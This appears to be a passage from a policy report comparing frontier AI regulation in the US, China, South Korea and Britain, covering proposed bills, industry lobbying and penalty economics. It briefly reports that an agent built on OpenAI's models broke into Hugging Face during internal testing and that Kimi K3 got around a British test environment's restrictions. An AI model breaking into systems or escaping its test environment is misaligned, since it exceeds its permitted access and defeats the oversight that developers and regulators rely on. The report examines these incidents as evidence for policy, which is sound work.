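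Voluntary measures do have the advantage of speed. The Accord's signatories are supposed to have auditors three months after signing, while a new law might take years to pass and another year or more to apply. Rules written in 2026 may also be a poor fit for the models of 2028. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

Critics reply that promises are least dependable when they become expensive to keep. Hatheway argued in May that government review would not be meaningful oversight without consequences, and that companies should not help design the system that reviews them. She also objected to making safety depend on who runs a company. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more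 powerful.

The industry's history supports the critics. As the first section described, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development partly because competitors were moving fast. A joint promise by six companies reduces that pressure, but a signatory could still save time by doing less than the others, and a new competitor would not be bound. The Accord's speed is a good reason to use it until Congress acts, but it doesn't justify opposing a law, because companies could keep their promises while Congress turned them into legal duties.

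### Three proposals for a federal law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious frontier AI bills that were under discussion by early December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ most in how much they let AI companies decide for themselves.

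#### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Obernolte introduced the first version in July. It applied to any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold the state laws use, and sorted developers into three tiers. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, all developers in these tiers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. The top tier began at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and included roughly five companies. The revenue threshold for frameworks and audits is a tenth of California's, so the bill would cover some heavily funded start-ups that California largely exempts.

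Companies in the top tier would also hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to assess developers continually. Licensing makes it harder for a company to choose an unqualified verifier that will go easy on it. But according to PolicyRisk, the July bill gave verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Victims would be unlikely to succeed in suing a careless verifier, so its main reason to be thorough would be the risk of losing its licence.

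The bill allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A company that broke one rule for 90 days could owe $90 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict development that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". But the July bill barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on transparency, audits and incident reporting. It also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, a gap that the advocacy group ARI criticised in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

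On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill is still the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Its verifiers could tell the government that a company's tests were poor, but they would have no official level of acceptable risk to hold the company to.

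#### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Independent verification organisations would do the testing here too, but a company could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

The difference matters most when officials are slow or unsure. MONITOR keeps a model off the market until somebody approves it, whereas under the other two bills a dangerous model goes on sale unless the government notices the danger and acts in time. Under MONITOR, a company would therefore have a strong reason to produce convincing evidence quickly, since any doubt would delay its sales. However, an overworked regulator could also keep useful, harmless models from the public for months.

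#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, from Democratic representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican representative Celeste Maloy, would go furthest in taking decisions away from companies. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the public or the companies' own staff used them. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

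The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require the company to keep a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this to ban fully automated AI research. The draft is the only one of the three proposals that deals directly with the speed of the race.

Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A clear liability rule could improve victims' chances in court enough to make extra testing worthwhile, even for a company that could afford a disaster. The rule would suit cases in which an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without being asked. It might not help much if a criminal asks a model for a weapon and the model complies, depending on how the final text defines "unintended".

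The government would need many more experts to do all this. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft proposed raising CAISI's annual budget from $15 million to $100 million, according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A $15 million budget would give CAISI $3 million to spend on each of five leading developers, while building a single leading model costs hundreds of millions. Private verifiers would ease the shortage of experts, but the developers would probably pay them.

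| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who sets the safety standard | Mostly the company | The new regulator, through the approval process | The government |
| Does release need approval? | No, but the government can block a model | Yes | No, but models must meet the standards and the government can block them |
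| Main consequence for a developer | Fines (up to $1 million per violation per day in the July version) | It cannot release an unapproved model | Civil penalties, plus liability for unintended harm to third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the commerce secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency orders. Frontier companies would probably replace their products several times during those 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the draft's biggest problem. They give no start date for MONITOR. The July version of FRONTIER gave officials 180 days to set up a confidential channel for reporting incidents.

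A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. But the bill's definitions cover only systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it.

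Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft bill, which would let the Commerce Department halt a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The court process would give a company a hearing and stated reasons, which were missing in June. But evidence that a disaster is imminent may arrive too late to prevent it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

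### Could any of the bills become law?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. According to Lau and colleagues, they will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. That is enough to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. But most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans even if they all voted together.

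Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They could instead attach AI rules to a bill the president badly wants, such as the annual defence bill, but he might still veto it. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

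A veto isn't certain either. The Accord allows for later regulation, and Trump's officials have already stopped models that worried them. Trump may be more willing to accept a law that leaves the final decision to his commerce secretary than one that gives it to judges or independent experts. But any published standard would limit the discretion his administration now has.

Some Republicans want to act. Maloy's support makes SAFE the only bipartisan bill of the three, and John Thune and Ted Cruz, two senior Republican senators, have worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a separate proposal about catastrophic risk. In a September poll by AP and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Purser told AP that she was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier, partly because states had put pressure on Congress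 by passing their own laws.

State laws could also be the hardest part of any deal. Companies have the most to gain from a federal law that replaces state rules, but all three of the new proposals would let states keep stronger rules. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. Democrats might have to offer the industry and its Republican allies something else to reach 60 votes. They also have not yet agreed on which committees should write the bill.

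## What have China, South Korea and Britain done?

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China must first satisfy the internet regulator, which brings China closer to licensing than the EU or any US state. South Korean law sets safety duties for the most powerful models, but the fines are tiny and the government is not yet imposing them. Britain has no law on frontier AI, and its government can test models before release only because the companies agree.

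### How a chatbot gets permission to launch in China

Since 2023, China's Interim Measures have required companies to assess the security of generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and to file those services with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. This covers typical public chatbots and image generators. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, describes how filing works, based on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. (Bit Wise is the pseudonym of a contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk.)

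The company tests its own model and sends officials a report, its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data. It also gives officials accounts to try the model before launch. If the officials are not satisfied with the model's answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. One lawyer said that companies don't really fail this process, though some may repeat it for a long time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a company can release a model on the day it submits its report.

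Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many companies now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed mostly support Sheehan on public chatbots. But the CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many models it has held back or for how long.

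The number of filings has grown quickly. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had accepted 190 models by August 2024. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245 services, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps that run on somebody else's filed model had registered with local offices through a simpler process. The CAC accepted 133 services in September and October alone, or more than two a day. Bit Wise heard in 2024 that officials were struggling to keep up, so they seem unlikely to examine every model closely.

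### What the Chinese tests look for

The filing tests mainly cover the content a model produces. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, analyses the May 2024 draft of the national standard that companies follow when preparing a filing. The draft lists 31 risks, and the category with the strictest tests includes "undermining national unity and social stability", which covers political content that China censors online. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must also decline more than 95% of the questions it should refuse, which concern only political content and discrimination.

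The draft did not require adversarial testing, so a model could pass by refusing direct questions even if a persistent user could trick it into answering. The draft also left out a passage from an earlier technical document that told developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation of the final standard, notes that the standard adds much more detail on matters such as keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data.

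According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a 2025 Chinese guide on AI emergencies asks companies to tell the authorities immediately about a serious incident if it happens five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or could have harmful social effects. Serious incidents include large data leaks and grave violations of "core socialist values".

Chinese officials have recently paid more attention to loss of control. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which the national standards committee TC260 prepared under the CAC's guidance, warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and might develop faster than people can predict and control. A government policy from May 2026 requires developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.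 China has also begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world.

The filing system is poorly suited to this danger because companies only have to file when they offer a service to the public in China. Research and internal use do not require a filing, as Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026) explains, so a company could run a powerful agent on its own computers for months without showing it to the CAC. Bit Wise also thinks some companies may launch abroad while they wait for approval at home, which would give foreign users the model before Chinese officials had finished reviewing it.

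A company that skips the filing risks having its product removed. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against unfiled and otherwise non-compliant AI products, and in the first phase officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents. Most were presumably small products rather than frontier models. A delayed launch, which costs money as testing does, is probably a bigger threat to a large developer.

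### China's plan for a broader law

China still has no single national law on AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on a comprehensive law and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. That could extend oversight to the development stage, which the filing system does not cover.

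Wang also said that developers must manage risks better and be open about dangers, incidents and security flaws, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*. To make compliance easier, the government plans transition periods and "sandboxes", where companies can try out products under relaxed rules. Wang does not seem to have given a date for the law. A vice minister of justice had already called the law a priority in May, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), so the November announcement is better evidence of intent than of progress.

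### South Korea's law has duties but hardly any penalty

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The EU's safety duties for frontier AI had applied since August 2025, but Korean officials called theirs a world first, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. Article 32 of the Korean act requires the developer of a model above a compute threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. The developer first judges whether it has done enough, and the ministry can order it to correct any shortcomings.

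When the Act took effect, however, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria for these duties. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models, so some may now qualify, but the government does not seem to have named any. A threshold that covers only future models gives companies time to prepare, but it also means Korea has no record yet of how the ministry would judge a frontier developer's safety work.

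The rest of the Act applies to more companies. Providers must label deepfakes and other AI-generated content that people could mistake for real. Extra duties apply to "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy, transport and lending. Foreign providers above certain revenue or user thresholds must appoint a representative in Korea, even if their models fall below the compute threshold. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) names OpenAI and Google as the companies this duty currently covers.

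The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. The ministry can impose it only on a company that ignores an order to correct a violation, so a company that waits for an order and then obeys it pays nothing. The extra month of tests in the first section's example would cost nearly 10,000 times as much as the maximum fine. An order might still hurt a company's reputation if the public heard about it, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

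The government has also promised not to investigate violations or impose fines for at least the first year, and it may extend this grace period. Enforcement will therefore begin in late January 2027 at the earliest. Until then, officials are advising companies on how to comply.

Many companies need the advice. Mok's *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (2026) cites a survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups in which 98% had no system for complying with the Act and nearly half said they did not know its details. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported that companies were still unsure what counted as high-impact AI six months after the Act took effect. The amendments that came into force that July directed public bodies to consider AI products first when buying, and provided help for people who have difficulty using AI. They did not make the Act stricter for frontier developers.

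These complaints are a fair argument for a grace period, since it would be harsh to fine a small company over a term the government has not clarified. They give less reason to exempt the largest developers from investigation, because those companies already publish safety frameworks and have staff who do this work.

### Britain tests models but cannot stop a release

Britain relies on its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give it access to models before release under voluntary agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies.

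AISI is well placed to find problems. Its budget is about £66 million a year, while Mint's *AI oversight* puts the budget of its US counterpart at $10 million (Rep. Trahan's office gives $15 million). Its staff don't have to rely on the developer's own tests, whereas officials often do under the EU's Code. But the developer decides whether to release the model, and it faces no penalty from AISI if it ignores a worrying result or refuses access to its next model.

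AISI's access also depends on the US government. For a time in 2026, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. AISI has since resumed its work, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British law could require companies to give access as a condition of selling in Britain, but it could not force the US government to allow that access. If the two governments disagreed, a company might have to keep its model out of Britain.

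Britain's Labour government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models. A draft bill was supposed to be ready by the end of that year, and then the government promised a consultation for late 2025. Neither had appeared by March 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. Andy Burnham has since become prime minister, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that a bill had still not moved forward by September. That month the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill to ban artificial superintelligence. It had no government support, and such bills rarely become law.

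Ministers defend the voluntary approach as flexible. Narayan said in August that the government would consider regulation if the agreements no longer protected the public. In October he announced plans to amend a cybersecurity bill before Parliament so that authorities could learn about serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, replied that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. She pointed out that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack, not to the companies whose models carried it out.

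A committee of MPs went much further in November, calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Developers had told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but the MPs found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The MPs also found that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models.

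The committee wants ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable, with AISI providing the technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the limits and could pause dangerous training or prohibit a release. This would give elected politicians the decision that the EU's Code leaves to each company. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator also makes sense, because companies may share more with scientists who cannot punish them. But the regulator would then depend on AISI's expertise.

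### Which approach puts most pressure on a company?

China puts the most pressure on a company to spend money before launch, because a company that cannot complete the filing cannot legally offer its chatbot to the public in China. The best evidence of this pressure is how companies prepare. NetEase, a technology company that sells compliance help, says provincial officials often demand better results than the standard requires. It recommends 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97%. NetEase profits when customers are cautious, but its advice is consistent with the lawyers' accounts of repeated rounds of testing.

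Much of this money goes to political censorship, though. A chatbot can refuse every forbidden question about Chinese history and still be good at breaking into computer networks. The Standard reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a British test environment in August 2026. Companies may also be able to cheat on parts of the filing, for instance by hiding the sources of their training data. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese developers compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

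Britain's tests are more relevant to catastrophic risk, and an embarrassing result could persuade a company to fix a model before release. But the pressure is weakest on the company that most needs it, one that is willing to ignore the result. The fines under South Korea's Act are currently so small that the Act gives frontier developers almost no financial reason to spend more on safety. No one appears to have measured how much any of the three systems has changed companies' safety spending, so this comparison depends mainly on what each government can do to a company that spends too little.

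Chinese officials can already delay a launch. China could make better use of that power if it added the planned safety standard for agents to the filing process, but officials would need to test what an agent can do as well as what it says.

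## How have AI companies influenced the rules?

A company that would lose money by complying with a safety law has a reason to spend money to stop it. In the first section's example, running the extra tests would leave the $20 billion company $100 million worse off, so it could profitably spend up to $100 million to keep a law from requiring them. A company that already tests carefully may want such a law, because its rivals would then bear the same cost. AI companies have lobbied both for and against safety laws. Their letters, successive drafts of the laws and campaign finance records show what the companies asked for and what changed. They seldom prove that the requests caused the changes, because officials usually had other reasons too.

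### The attempt to keep models out of the AI Act

In November 2023, a few weeks before negotiators settled the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy turned against binding duties for general-purpose models. On 9 November, the European Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because member states objected to any regulation of these models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation" in a joint paper, using codes of conduct with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

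Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, were building such models and feared excessive regulation. Taylor Wessing and Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, attribute the governments' position to pressure from national AI companies. That is plausible, but the governments may also have wanted to protect a domestic industry without being prompted.

AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to warn against dropping these models from the Act. The proposal failed on its main point because the December deal included binding duties backed by fines. The Code of Practice is voluntary and resembles the three governments' idea, but the duties behind it are binding.

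### Pressure on the Code and the Omnibus

The Code gave companies a new way to bargain, because they could refuse to sign it. According to a discussion published by Tech Policy Press, the Commission was under pressure to prove that the AI Act did not obstruct innovation, and signatures from AI companies would be the best proof. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that this pressure let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. Meta said in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign.

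Nemitz and Oueslati also wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies an advantage over the other participants through private meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, which campaigns for stricter oversight. They are well informed but not neutral, and they do not name a passage that changed because of this access.

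One change between drafts did favour developers. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, early drafts treated violations of fundamental rights as a core systemic risk, but the third required a company to address them only if it found such a risk. The drafters explained that a developer cannot know all the ways other firms will use its model, so those firms should be responsible. The third draft was public before the companies got early access to the final version, so that access cannot explain the change, although earlier lobbying might.

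The companies did not get everything they wanted. The trade group CCIA still called the finished Code a "disproportionate burden", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025). Such complaints are weak evidence that a rule is unworkable. Nemitz and Oueslati recall that Google once said it could not handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

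Industry also asked for a delay to the Act itself. In an open letter in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The AI Omnibus later postponed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months but left the duties for general-purpose models, including frontier models, unchanged. Lobbying is not the only possible explanation for the postponement, because the technical standards were late.

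### What Anthropic asked for on SB 1047

The best-documented case is SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, because Anthropic put its requests in writing about three weeks before legislators amended the bill. Anthropic (2024) told a committee chair on 23 July that it did not support the bill as written. It wanted the state to require each company to publish a safety plan but let the company decide what the plan contained. Under its proposal, the state would punish a company for lying about its plan or failing to carry it out, and the company would share liability if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe.

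The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the amendments of 15 August. The source for the changes is *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote while working for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill. The source for the two failed requests is Anthropic's next letter.

| What Anthropic asked for | What happened in August |
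|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Legislators abolished it but gave its main tasks to an existing agency |
| Sharply limit penalties before any harm occurs | Penalties would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat |
| Consider the quality of a company's safety plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Added |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Removed |
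| Exempt anyone who spends less than $10 million on modifying a model | Added |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Not adopted |
| Remove identity checks on cloud computing customers | Not adopted |

Senator Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, which is direct evidence that the company influenced the text (Los Angeles Times, 2024). Anthropic was not the only influence, since Calvin credits conversations with academics, open-source developers and industry, and the start-up investor Y Combinator had also attacked the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024).

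The limit on penalties mattered most. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for officials to know which precautions work, and that the threat of liability would encourage companies to use their own expertise. This is a serious argument, but, as the first section explained, liability is weakest for the disasters the bill was meant to prevent.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. On the same day, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should handle national security risks and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Newsom vetoed the bill, but the reasons he gave were different from OpenAI's.

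SB 53, the law that followed, is closer to Anthropic's original proposal because it lets companies decide what their safety plans contain and gives them 15 days to report most incidents. But it left out the liability rule, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal in its July letter. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, which shows that a frontier company can support binding rules, though the law required little of a company that already published a safety framework.

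In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom on OpenAI's behalf to treat developers as compliant with state law if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already had a federal agreement and had just announced that it would sign the Code. California's SB 53 contains no such general exemption.

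### How New York's bill came to resemble California's

New York's RAISE Act changed after the legislature had passed it. In December 2025, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the text with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her version cut the maximum fine from $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, to $1 million for any violation, The American Prospect reported. The magazine also reported that the industry association Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who had opposed the bill for months, had recently held fundraisers for her.

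New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after it passes, without publishing the details. This gave technology lobbyists time to campaign against the RAISE Act's stricter terms both before and after she signed it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her and welcomed the act's alignment with California.

The fundraisers may not have led to the weaker text, though the two look suspicious together. Hochul's changes went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's, according to sources quoted in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Hochul said the original text was not specific enough. She may also have worried about President Trump, who signed his order against state AI laws that same week.

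Legislators then recovered some of what she had removed, according to City & State New York (2025). They secured a higher fine for repeat violations, for example, but not the original ban on unreasonable risk.

### Election money and the push to override state laws

Federal preemption would let companies replace these separate state fights with a single one in Washington. OpenAI had already argued in its 2024 letter for federal rules instead of a "patchwork of state laws". Attempts to pass preemption in Congress failed in 2025, and parts of the industry began spending heavily on the 2026 elections.

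The money went to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both stress their independence from these groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The table's spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
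|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Election spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time | 10 of 17 |

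A tracker run by the writer Molly White gives a lower count of $79 million in spending across 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). By September, Anthropic had provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money for the nonprofit must not go towards elections. Amodei gave $1 million himself.

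The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's spending did not put an opponent of regulation in that seat, but it may have discouraged other politicians from writing such laws.

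Leading the Future's high success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it spent much of its money on candidates in safe seats. The candidate it spent the most on in a competitive general election, the Republican Darline Graham, lost a Senate race in South Carolina. It also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then backed state AI rules. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

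Public First has allies in Congress. It supported Wiener, who won a House seat, and Celeste Maloy, the Republican co-sponsor of the draft SAFE AI Act. Its money may have helped Wiener win, but it does not explain his views, since he was writing AI safety laws long before the group existed.

Opponents of regulation would have an advantage even with fewer victories, because a federal bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and must survive a possible veto. A donor who wants no new law therefore needs far fewer allies than one who wants to pass a law.

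### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). The company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and SB 53 had not required the company to disclose it.

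Granting the request would close a gap, since a model can do damage before its release. But OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass an outsider's security and expose confidential information. A model that deceived its developers without breaking into anyone else's computers might not count. OpenAI also made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether legislators had time to act.

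Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53, welcomed the proposal but found the company's account of its past support "a little funny". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, noted that less than a year earlier some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. OpenAI's change of position may be sincere, but it also helped the company look responsible after an embarrassing incident, and the company had already begun paying for some of the safeguards it wanted the law to require.

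### Do large companies want rules that burden smaller rivals?

Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, thinks OpenAI's proposal could create a regulatory "moat". He said smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff, technology and internal reviews if the requirements eventually applied to them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot".

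A fixed compliance cost would burden a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold much more than a market leader, which supports part of this argument. If compliance cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but only about 0.015% for Anthropic at its recent rate of sales.

But most start-ups are below the threshold, and the large companies have not tried to lower it. OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers from costly requirements. Anthropic told him that SB 1047 would largely spare smaller developers, and it had asked for an exemption for small modifications. These requests would be strange if the companies aimed to burden start-ups.

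The theory also doesn't fit well with who opposed the rules. Y Combinator, Mistral and Aleph Alpha feared that regulation would hurt younger companies, but OpenAI fought SB 1047 and Meta refused to sign the EU's Code. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm holds a large stake in OpenAI, yet both men pay for a campaign against strict rules. If those rules mainly protected OpenAI from competition, its investors would have less reason to fight them. This is only indirect evidence, because their firm also invests in other companies.

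A company may welcome rules that make its largest rivals match precautions it already takes. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law could impose similar costs and delays on a competitor that had avoided them. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. One of the main purposes of regulation is to ease the competitive pressure to skip precautions, so a company's self-interest is no reason to reject its proposal. The wording still needs scrutiny, because a company can ask for a rule that covers its rivals' weaknesses and leaves out its own.

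## Are the penalties large enough to change a company's decision?

The EU's maximum fine is large enough to make expensive safety tests worth paying for, provided the company thinks the regulator has a fair chance of catching it if it skips them. But recent EU fines on technology companies have been well below the legal maximum, and companies can spend years fighting them in court. The penalties in the US state laws are far too small to make such tests worth paying for.

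### When does a fine make testing worthwhile?

A company that considers only money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it loses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the condition for compliance as k < ρ(F + L), where k is the cost of complying, ρ is the chance of punishment, F is the fine and L is the damage to the company's reputation. For frontier AI, the right-hand side should also include the company's own expected loss from an accident, because testing reduces that loss even if no regulator is watching.

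The company in the first section could spend $200 million on tests that would halve the chance of a $100 billion disaster. It has only $20 billion in assets to lose, so the tests would reduce its own expected losses by $100 million. Suppose it also has a yearly turnover of $30 billion and a one-in-five chance of a fine if it skips the tests. The table excludes any effect on reputation.

| Penalty | Fine | Expected fine | Expected fine plus the company's own expected loss | Worth spending $200 million on tests? |
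|---|---|---|---|---|
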